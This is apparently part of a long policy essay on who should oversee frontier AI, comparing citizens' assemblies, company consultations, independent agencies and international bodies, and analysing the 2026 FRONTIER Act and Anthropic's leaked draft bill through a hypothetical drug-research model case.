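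| True public support | Members | Chance of starting with a majority on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 21% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% |
| 55% | 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 100 | 2% |

An unlucky draw matters less than these figures suggest, because members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments. But a vote of 52 to 48 in an assembly of 100 is very weak evidence of what the public would decide. A lopsided vote is better evidence, because if the public were evenly split, a random draw would put 65 or more members on a given side less than once in 500 draws.

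Differences in who refuses an invitation distort an assembly more than chance does. Suppose that 4 per cent of people who want strict limits accept, compared with 5 per cent of people who don't. Supporters of strict limits then make up 49.4 per cent of the volunteers, although they are 55 per cent of the public. The chance that 100 randomly chosen volunteers will start with a majority against strict limits rises from 13 per cent to about 50. With 1,000 members it is about 63 per cent, because a larger assembly matches the pool of volunteers more closely.

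Stratification corrects only for characteristics that the organisers measure and use in selection. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer at every age and level of education, targets for age and education won't stop them from being overrepresented. The Swiss organisers asked people what they thought of AI, but they don't list those opinions among their targets. They also suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it. Nearly half the members of the public they surveyed said they were at least fairly familiar with AI, and nobody knows how the other 6,266 households would have answered.

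### Why should anyone else accept the result?

The argument for deferring to an assembly is that a fair lottery selects a cross-section of the public, and the people selected get time, information and a proper discussion, which most people never have. On this view, their conclusion is a good estimate of what the whole public would think under the same conditions, so people who weren't chosen have a reason to treat it as their own.

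In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont disputes the last step of this argument. She argues that deliberation makes an assembly less representative. Its members start out resembling the public, but become less typical over four weekends of evidence and argument, especially if the discussion is good. Suppose an assembly begins by opposing a pause in frontier development and ends up supporting one, while the public still opposes it. A citizen who opposes the pause can't say that people like her support it. She would have to defer to the assembly's judgment, which Lafont calls "blind deference" because citizens have no control over the assembly's members.

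Her objection is strongest against assemblies with the power to decide. Nobody votes for the members, so they have no public mandate, and nobody can remove them for a disastrous mistake. Elected politicians often escape punishment too, but they at least have to defend their record.

Defenders of assemblies reply that everyone relies on other people's judgement, and that this reliance isn't blind if one knows how those people were chosen and can read their reasons. They add that members have no donors to please and no re-election to seek, which would be a real advantage in an area where rich companies lobby hard. Some also argue that people form a bond with members who resemble them. That may well explain why people see an assembly as legitimate, but feeling represented doesn't give them control, so Lafont's question about normative legitimacy remains open.

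Lafont would keep assemblies but use them to inform public debate, for example by showing where considered opinion differs from first reactions, and leave it to the public to be persuaded or not. Her criticism would apply to an assembly that could order a company to withdraw a model, but much less to one that advised on the acceptable level of AI risk before a parliamentary vote.

The organisers' influence is a separate problem, and limiting the assembly to an advisory role doesn't solve it. Organisers choose the question, the speakers and the reading material. If they ask "How can our country get the benefits of AI safely?", they leave out the option of waiting. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that mini-publics can end up serving the authorities that set them up, whereas democratic legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from those authorities on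 their own initiative.

The Swiss assembly illustrates the difficulty. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for it, hosted it and supplied the main speaker. One of the 20 proposals called for long-term public funding for AI research and listed EPFL first among its examples. By the end, members had on average become more favourable to AI. This doesn't prove that the centre steered them. They rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and supporting a respected local university is an unsurprising proposal. But a sceptic who wasn't in the room can't easily rule it out. Organisers could reduce the suspicion by letting critics and supporters of AI jointly choose the speakers. That would be harder for frontier safety than for most subjects, because many of the specialists work for the developers.

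### Who likes the idea

For *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 14,000 people in 15 Western European countries in spring 2020. They asked whether it would be good to let randomly selected citizens make decisions *instead of* politicians, a radical version of the idea. Average support was 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 18 per cent gave it 0, and 6 per cent gave it 10.

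Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own grasp of politics and a low opinion of political elites. These people are also the least likely to accept an invitation. An assembly may therefore be accepted by many who don't take part, but underrepresent the citizens who support it most.

Pilet and colleagues also suspected that people like assemblies when they expect to win. They told a random half of the respondents how many people in their country shared their views on European integration, immigration and social benefits. Among those who were told, people in the majority supported assemblies more than people in the minority on all three issues, but the differences were small on two. By the published estimates, people with 70 per cent of the country on their side supported an assembly on European integration about 0.2 points more than people with 30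 per cent, and one on immigration about 0.3 points more. The difference was larger on social benefits, but it was larger still among people who had been told nothing, so the information can't have produced it. Expecting to win seems to matter, though less than the researchers' conclusion might suggest.

People are more supportive of assemblies that only advise. In a 2019 survey of 1,018 people in Northern Ireland, average support for an advisory assembly was 6.7 out of 10. The places and questions differ too much for an exact comparison with the 15-country survey, but conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland also suggest this preference. Bächtiger, in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, reports that people in all three countries found assemblies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards such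 as large assemblies or large majorities, which is sensible because chance can change the result of a vote as close as 52 to 48.

### "People like me"

The Northern Irish survey tested whether resemblance matters. Researchers told people about an assembly of 49 residents who had spent a day discussing whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, one of the region's most divisive questions. Respondents rated how far the members were like them in experience and background. The members averaged 6.1 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for politicians.

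Each extra point of resemblance was associated with about 0.65 points more support for assemblies in general and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this assembly's conclusion, even after controlling for whether respondents liked the conclusion. Unionists and nationalists each thought it slightly more important to include their own side, but both rated the importance of including the other side at nearly 8 out of 10.

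These are correlations, and someone who already likes assemblies may be quicker to see the members as similar. An experiment with 1,308 Irish adults in late 2022 provides better evidence. It varied how well an imaginary assembly matched the population. Everyone read that parliament had made a decision they disliked about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every adult. Some also read that an assembly had considered the question first and reached the same conclusion.

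| Assembly's make-up | Rise in perceived fairness, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| Close match to the population | 1.7 |
| 5 points too many university graduates | 0.9 |
| 5 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | 0.8 |
| 20 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | None |

Most real assemblies could not guarantee a gap as small as 5 points, yet a gap of that size removed about half the benefit. In practice, hardly anybody checks for such gaps, and newspapers seldom report them. An assembly on AI might get more scrutiny, since a company that disliked its advice could pay a statistician to check.

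### When the government says no

Germann et al. (2022, *Scaling Up*) ran a similar experiment with 1,309 Irish citizens in the winter of 2020–21. The decision was again about a basic income, with every participant on the losing side. They varied whether an assembly took part, whether the final decision followed or overruled it, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision.

| Change to the procedure | Perceived fairness (0–10) | Acceptance of the decision (0–10) |
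|---|---|---|
| Add an assembly whose advice prevails | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Add an assembly whose advice is overruled | +0.5 | No clear effect |
| Hold a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

As in the Swedish experiments on fair process, the effect on acceptance was smaller than the effect on perceived fairness. The assembly's benefit was limited to people with little trust in politicians. Those with more trust were equally willing to accept the decision with or without an assembly.

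The first two rows differ in what the assembly advised as well as in whether the government followed the advice. The assembly had rejected the respondent's view when its advice prevailed, and had agreed with her when it was overruled. Hearing that ordinary people had considered her opinion and rejected it may have made losing easier to accept. This could be true even though Germann et al. found no sign that an assembly changed people's minds about the policy, because people can come to respect a decision they still disagree with.

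Germann et al. found no backlash when politicians overruled an assembly, but a Belgian experiment by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere did. In summer 2020 they showed 3,102 Flemish adults newspaper-style articles about €10 million of extra spending on transport. In some versions, the Flemish government had asked 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice. Compared with an ordinary government decision, following all of the advice raised perceived fairness by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale and acceptance by 0.45. Ignoring it lowered fairness by 0.64 and acceptance by 0.53, and slightly reduced trust in the government. Even following only one of the assembly's two suggestions seemed to do slightly worse than never asking for advice.

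The two results may conflict because the Belgian articles presented the assembly as the government's own initiative, so ignoring it could look like a broken promise. The Irish scenario involved no such promise. A government that wants an assembly's help with AI should therefore probably say beforehand which decisions are open and how it will reply, and shouldn't ask if it has already made up its mind.

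### Ireland and France

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often cite Ireland's. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the constitutional ban on abortion, a subject that most politicians preferred to avoid. Over five weekends the assembly heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 87 per cent of members voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion without restricting the reasons for it. Many commentators thought the assembly far more liberal than the country. A parliamentary committee then examined its advice, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66 per cent to 34.

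The assembly was only partly responsible for the change. Public opinion had been moving for years, and the change got its authority from the referendum rather than the lottery. But the sequence fits Lafont's view of what an assembly is for, since the public made its own decision after a long debate that the assembly had helped to start. According to a survey that Germann et al. cite, about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly, and about half could correctly describe its main features.

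Few citizens' assemblies are well known. After a citizens' panel on transport in Brussels, researchers contacted 336 people who had volunteered for it but were not selected. Most of them had not followed it. If even volunteers don't follow an assembly, it is unlikely to reassure a whole country unless the press covers it.

France's climate convention began with more ambition. In 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests, which had started over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. The citizens made 149 proposals. According to figures reported by Germann et al., the government rejected 53 per cent of them and weakened or altered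 another 37 per cent. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Ireland's assembly had one constitutional question that voters could settle with a yes or no. France's had to propose changes to much of the economy, and each proposal gave some ministry or industry a reason to object. Macron had also made a promise that a president shouldn't make, because parliament has its own right to amend laws. An assembly on AI could be given a question close to the Irish kind, such as whether a company may release a model's weights if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Most have instead been given a broad question like France's, about what to do about AI.

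Even a suitable question doesn't guarantee success. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care. The amendments came out of a later assembly, but the government had changed the assembly's wording.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted the public about AI, but none of them gave participants the power to block anything.

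In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions online, without meeting or hearing evidence. Anthropic turned the most widely supported suggestions into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of this list overlapped in substance with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The model trained on the public's list performed about as well as the original and showed less social bias. The experiment had little lasting effect on Anthropic's commercial models, whose constitution gained one principle from it in 2024, about respect for people with disabilities.

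OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. The teams tried online deliberation, video discussions and other ways of finding common ground. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025, the company reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should respond to difficult requests, and it made some changes to its published rules for model behaviour as a result. OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make.

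Meta's community forums are closer to real deliberation. In October 2023, the company funded a forum on generative AI, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, met online. They read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. This design, called a deliberative poll, measures how opinions change rather than producing joint recommendations. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, for instance whether they may seem human if users know they aren't. Meta said it would take the results into account, which left it free not to follow them. In 2025, the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

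These exercises may well have improved the products. But as oversight they share the weakness of all self-governance, because a company that asks the public how a chatbot should behave can still decide by itself whether the model is safe to release.

### What governments and universities have asked

Taiwan's assembly of March 2024 had the clearest effect on law. Fraudsters were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities seemed to recommend investments. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people for a day of online discussion. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share responsibility for losses. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly probably affected the law's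 content and public support for it more than whether it passed.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in the same months, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The government invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing their hopes and fears for AI in Europe. The Innovation in Politics Institute describes the panel as the first consultation on AI that an EU institution had launched. But negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, two months before the panel first met. Its members could still comment on how the EU should apply the law, but they met too late to influence its main provisions.

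Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked 40 randomly selected residents how county offices should use AI. Over three weekends they considered bias, accuracy, openness and the environmental impact of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's notice for a November 2026 discussion of the results. The Brussels assembly on digital technology that met this autumn is the fourth in a series on climate. Hannaert reports that the region and its environment agency organised it.

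| Exercise | Who paid or organised | Who set the question | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic and a non-profit | One principle for its commercial models |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI and the ten teams | A new team, and later a public survey |
| Meta forum, 2023 | Meta | Meta and Stanford | No binding commitment |
| Taiwan, 2024 | National government | Digital ministry | An anti-fraud law with similar duties |
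| Belgium, 2024 | National government | National government | Came after the deal on the AI Act |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some rules for model behaviour |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center and the Mercator foundation | The organisers chose AI; members chose the issues | No official response reported |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | County, with non-profit partners; funder not reported | County | No official response reported |
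| Brussels, 2026 | Regional government | Regional government | Too early to tell |

More assemblies may follow. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a citizens' assembly on Britain's AI policy, and in July Citizens' Track on AI published proposals for including citizens in the next UN dialogue.

The governments and universities mostly asked about everyday uses of AI, and none of the nine exercises asked a random sample of the public how much risk a frontier developer should be allowed to take. The subject might have come up in Switzerland, where the members chose their own issues and 63 per cent of survey respondents were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members warned against letting AI systems make decisions on their own, but their 20 proposals were mainly about education, jobs, copyright and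 crime, and none called for testing powerful models before release. Perhaps they thought other matters were more urgent, or felt that a Swiss assembly could do little about American laboratories. Assembly members also tend to rely on the evidence they are given, and a general introduction to AI leaves little time for catastrophic risk.

Choosing the task carefully may therefore matter as much as choosing the members. Xiyue (2026), who admires assemblies, similarly argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general belief in deliberation doesn't settle which questions about AI assemblies are suited to.

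### An assembly for the whole world

Landemore and Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want to put the hardest question, the pace of frontier AI, to a global assembly. Their case rests on comparing the AI race to a "stag hunt", a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, but if one runs off after a hare, the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and chases a hare only out of fear that another hunter will. This differs from the view that each country gains by being lenient whatever the others do.

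Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both slow down, a country that races gains 4 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gains nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same, even without the threat of a penalty.

Landemore and Tang think that confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators can provide some of this verification. But if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that belongs to no company or country could be a more credible witness.

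If the race is a stag hunt, this argument for an assembly is better than the usual appeal to participation. It is less clear that an assembly would work. Its members can say what pace would be acceptable, but they can't inspect a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, so they would depend on the same evaluators as everyone else. A government that believes it is winning also may not see the race as a stag hunt.

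A global lottery would be difficult. A random draw of 100 people from the world's population would contain, on average, about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. That is fair to individuals, but an American president could easily tell voters that their four compatriots had been outvoted on the future of an American industry. Organisers would also need the Chinese government's permission to invite people at random, and some assurance that members who contradicted the government would be safe when they returned home.

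## Trade-offs in designing AI safety institutions

A global assembly might be more popular than an inspectorate but unable to carry out inspections. People who design AI oversight therefore have to decide how much speed, skill or secrecy to give up for public acceptance, and which body should do which task.

### Should designers aim for public approval?

The case for designing oversight around public perception is that oversight of frontier AI has to last for decades, and it won't last unless the public accepts it. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily from a body they think has the right to decide. So designers should build whatever body the public would see as most legitimate.

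The premise that an institution needs public trust to last is mostly right. Protesters helped undo much of the EU's cattle slaughter programme, and politicians press the ECB harder when the public trusts it less. An agency can last for years while most people know little about it, but only until it does something they hate. The premise about perceived legitimacy is weaker than it sounds, since in the Swedish experiments a welcome result raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. People have to believe a bridge is safe before they'll drive over it, but engineers don't choose the design that looks safest. Similarly, even if both premises were true, it wouldn't follow that designers should choose the institution that looks most legitimate.

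Popularity is valuable only in proportion to how well an agency does its job. Suppose a strict agency would stop 90 per cent of dangerous models, but so many people resent it that it has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next election. A more popular agency would stop 60 per cent and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If an abolished agency stops nothing, the strict agency can expect to stop 45 per cent of dangerous models after the election and the popular one 54 per cent, so designers should choose the popular one. But if the popular agency would stop only 40 per cent while it existed, its expected figure would fall to 36 per cent, and designers should choose the strict one.

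Critics of this approach can point out that the public knows little about AI oversight. Many Americans have no view on who should lead it, and people on average only slightly prefer governments to firms as rule-makers. But people don't need to understand biological testing to have a reasonable view about who should be allowed to expose them to a risk. Weak opinions also leave designers a lot of freedom. The American polls count heavily against giving companies the final say, but they give almost no guidance on whether an agency should have one head or five commissioners.

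An overseer can also shape how the public sees it. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that people's acceptance of an authority doesn't count in its favour if the authority's own power produced that acceptance. For an AI overseer, one could ask whether people would still accept it if they knew who chose its evaluators, who paid them and what they had missed. Researchers could test this by giving those facts to a random half of survey respondents. If support collapses in that half, it would probably have collapsed after the first accident too.

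A body that the public trusts may still oversee AI poorly. An agency that approved every model could please users for years, because nobody would see the dangers it missed. Designers who look only at public approval will also neglect people outside the electorate, since an American agency wins no support from American voters by protecting Kenyans.

Public opinion should therefore count for a lot in setting the acceptable level of risk and very little in judging whether a test is sound. When choosing the institution's overall design, it makes sense to ask first which designs could do the job and would have a right to, and then which of those the public would tolerate.

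### One model, four overseers

Suppose a company has finished a model that speeds up drug research. Testers gave 40 people without scientific training a written exercise about a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. Three of the 20 who could use the model succeeded, compared with one of the 20 who had only a search engine. The result is worrying but far from conclusive, because even if the model made no difference, the group using it would get at least three of the four successes about 30 per cent of the time.

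A trial with 400 people would probably settle the matter, but it would take 60 days. Two rivals, one of them abroad, expect to have similar models in three weeks. The testers can't publish the exercise or the answers, because both would help an attacker.

**The company** could decide within a day, and its staff know the model better than anyone. But if it waits for the trial, it will reach the market after both rivals, and the world will have gained only three weeks of safety. This is a real argument, but every company in the race can make it, and if they all do, nobody waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. The company would most likely add some filters, release the model and describe the test in a long risk report. Readers would depend on the company's selection of facts. In *Dario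 Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

**An independent agency** with legal powers could order the larger trial and make the domestic rival wait as well. Its greatest advantage is that no company would then lose its place to a domestic competitor by being careful. The agency could keep the foreign rival's model off the home market, at least officially, but couldn't stop the rival from selling it elsewhere. Staff with security clearance could read the secret results.

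The agency would struggle to keep public acceptance even when it was right to delay a model, because the delay would usually look like a mistake afterwards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, and that 60 days of delay costs $2 billion. Waiting is clearly right, since it avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. But nine times out of ten the trial will clear the model, and the agency will look as if it wasted $2 billion and held up medical research for nothing.

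**An international body** is the only one of the four that could in principle make all three companies wait, but it would need the consent of governments whose own companies are in the race. It would also have to show the dangerous exercise to officials from several countries, any of whom could leak it. A more realistic job would be to agree in advance on how to run such a trial, so that officials in Washington would accept a result from London and nobody would have to repeat the trial.

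**A citizens' assembly** couldn't handle this case, because recruiting members takes months, the decision is due in three weeks, and the members couldn't see the most important evidence. But a year earlier, without seeing secret evidence, an assembly could have answered the underlying question of how long everyone else should wait for a model's benefits when it might help an amateur kill thousands of people and the evidence is unclear. If the legislature had approved the assembly's answer, the agency would know what to do about the three successes out of 20.

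The table compares the four types of institution. "E" marks a judgement based mainly on evidence (surveys, experiments or the record of existing bodies). "I" marks an inference from how such a body would work.

| | AI company | Independent agency | International body | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days (E) | Weeks, if it already has access (I) | Months or more (I) | Months (E) |
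| Technical knowledge | The most, with gaps (E) | Good if it can recruit (E) | Borrowed from member states (I) | Learned from invited experts (E) |
| Handling secrets | Keeps them, perhaps too well (I) | Manageable with cleared staff (I) | More people could leak them (I) | Members can't see the key evidence (I) |
| Exposure to capture | Built-in conflict of interest (E) | From industry and the governing party (E) | From its most powerful members (I) | From organisers and speakers (I) |
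| Reach across borders | Its own models everywhere (E) | Its home market (E) | Wherever governments cooperate (E) | None without a government (E) |
| Answerability | To shareholders and courts (E) | To legislators and courts (E) | To governments (E) | Very little once it disbands (E) |
| Public acceptance | Few want it to have the final say (E) | Fair in polls (E), lower after an unwelcome ruling (I) | Varies greatly by country (E) | Better as adviser than decider (E) |

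The bottom row is the least certain because it requires extrapolating from general polls and experiments on other subjects to a blocked drug-research model.

### Dividing the work

An obvious response is to give each task to the institution that does it best. A legislature, perhaps advised by an assembly, would set the acceptable level of risk. Licensed evaluators would test the models, an agency would decide on release, and countries would agree on common standards but enforce them domestically. In theory, this arrangement avoids most of the weaknesses in the table, but it also requires several handovers between institutions, and each handover can fail.

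A legislature may pass a safety rule that is too vague to test models against. If the law forbids models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, contracted evaluators have to decide which test results count as unreasonable, a value judgement that elected politicians should have made. Vague rules tempt politicians because they can then criticise either outcome later. A citizens' assembly could advise on a more precise rule, but politicians can ignore its advice, as French politicians did with most of the proposals from their country's climate convention. Parliament could at least commit beforehand to a public vote on the assembly's answer.

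When an evaluator reports to an agency, each may rely on the other to catch problems. Suppose an evaluator catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and an agency that checks the evidence itself catches half of the rest. Together they catch 90 per cent. If the agency approves the evaluator's report without checking the evidence, they catch only 80 per cent. If the evaluator also becomes less thorough because it expects the agency to check, they may catch fewer than the evaluator would have caught alone.

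Regulators can't do every safety test themselves, but an agency that delegates testing needs enough of its own experts to notice when an evaluator's report is wrong. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The agency's officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, though delegation wasn't the only cause.

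Institutions can also shift blame to the bodies above them. An agency that blocks a popular model can say it only applied the legislature's rule, while the legislature says the agency misread it. European governments did something similar over glyphosate when they left an unpopular decision to the European Commission. One remedy is to require a single named official to sign each release decision, publish the reasons and explain any departure from the evaluators' advice. This won't stop politicians from shifting blame, but it makes clearer who decided what.

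International standards that rely on national enforcement fail when a country signs them but applies them leniently to its own companies. Civil aviation partly addresses this problem through the US Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether other countries' authorities enforce international safety standards. After it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained its rating in 2015. This limit on access to a large market gave India some incentive to enforce the standards, without the need for an international enforcement body. A similar system for AI would work only if the countries with the largest markets were willing to use it against each other.

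Each handover also takes time. If four bodies each needed two weeks, the larger trial of the drug-research model would be delayed by eight weeks. The legislature, the assembly and the international negotiators should therefore finish their work before a case arises, so that only the evaluator and the agency have to act when it does.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides the work in roughly this way. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and three colleagues. It grew out of a much longer draft from June, which ran to 269 pages. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too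 little about the dangers of advanced AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the July text in September, when the bill was still in committee. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

Under the bill, an official in the Commerce Department would license evaluators, called independent verification organizations. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging a developer's safeguards. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce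 within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon or loss of control. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

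Rep. Scott Peters, a Democrat, says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that researchers and civil society groups improved the bill, and that he prefers its uniform standards to a patchwork of state laws. Supporters also like that its duties increase with a company's size. The newsletter Policy Gradients explains that an outside auditor would check whether a large developer followed its own framework, while only the very largest developers would have a licensed evaluator judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

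The bill's weakest point is the choice of acceptable risk. Safeguards are "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an evaluator expects $300 billion of benefits and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Another evaluator who puts the chance at 4 per cent gets expected damage of $400 billion, so the model fails. The calculations don't settle how many dollars a life is worth, or whether large gains for a company's customers can justify a risk to people who never use its products. Congress would leave those questions to a Commerce official and to evaluators hired by the developers.

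Evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over a disaster unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct. This immunity makes sense because one catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator, and few firms would enter the business without protection. But it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat that an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards that it hadn't reported.

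The bill's compute threshold is a simpler flaw that may matter more. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill would probably not cover models like these.

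### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The threshold for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)).

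The two texts differ much more on who decides. The table draws on the FRONTIER Act's text and on Hashim's (2026) detailed comparison of the two in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | A Commerce official licenses them | They certify themselves and register |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
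| What the government must show | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Enough to convince a court that owes Commerce no deference |
| Who can tighten standards for evaluators | The Commerce official | Only Congress |
| Effect on the states | Overrides state laws on frontier safety | The same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Critics reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it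 is today. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company with a reputation for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. In June, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, makes a serious argument that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. An order that followed no standing procedure had kept the company's own models off the market for weeks in June. A court is also more independent than the Secretary of Commerce, because federal judges hold office for life and the Secretary serves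 in the president's cabinet. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino accepts that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. He said that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this promise to the criticism. Mowshowitz replies that the government needs to be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He still wants developers to be able to challenge the order quickly in court.

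### What the bills would do with the drug-research model

Neither bill requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, so someone would have to act within three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably issue a provisional order based on three successes against one. But the order would lapse after 45 days, and the trial takes 60. If the developer asked for a hearing the day after receiving the order, the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days, and the order would lapse a week after that, on about day 38. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to sign a final order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, about three weeks before the trial results arrived.

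Each order also applies to only one developer and its affiliates, so the Secretary would need separate findings for the two rivals, whose models might not have been through the same test. An agency's main advantage is that it can make competitors wait together, and the bill makes little use of this. Congress could fix both problems by allowing a pause on all models with similar abilities for as long as a specified test takes, up to 90 days.

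The public would hear little at first, because the Secretary would only have to publish final orders, with secrets removed. Provisional orders would have to go to congressional committees within three days. The developer's first hearing would be before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks, so the Secretary would in effect be reviewing their own order. The developer could then go to court.

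Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge, and a result that could easily be due to chance would be weak evidence. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer and to patients waiting for new drugs. Commerce would probably either lose or wait for the trial and bring its case after all three models were on sale. If it lost, the government could still say that it had tried, and the public would have the reasoning of a judge whom the president can't dismiss.

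Americans' reaction to the bills is hard to predict. Verasight found in June that 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans supported a government power to block risky systems, and that 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans wanted independent reviews. Both bills provide a version of each. They differ on who would choose the reviewer and whether a minister or a judge would do the blocking, but Verasight didn't ask about either.

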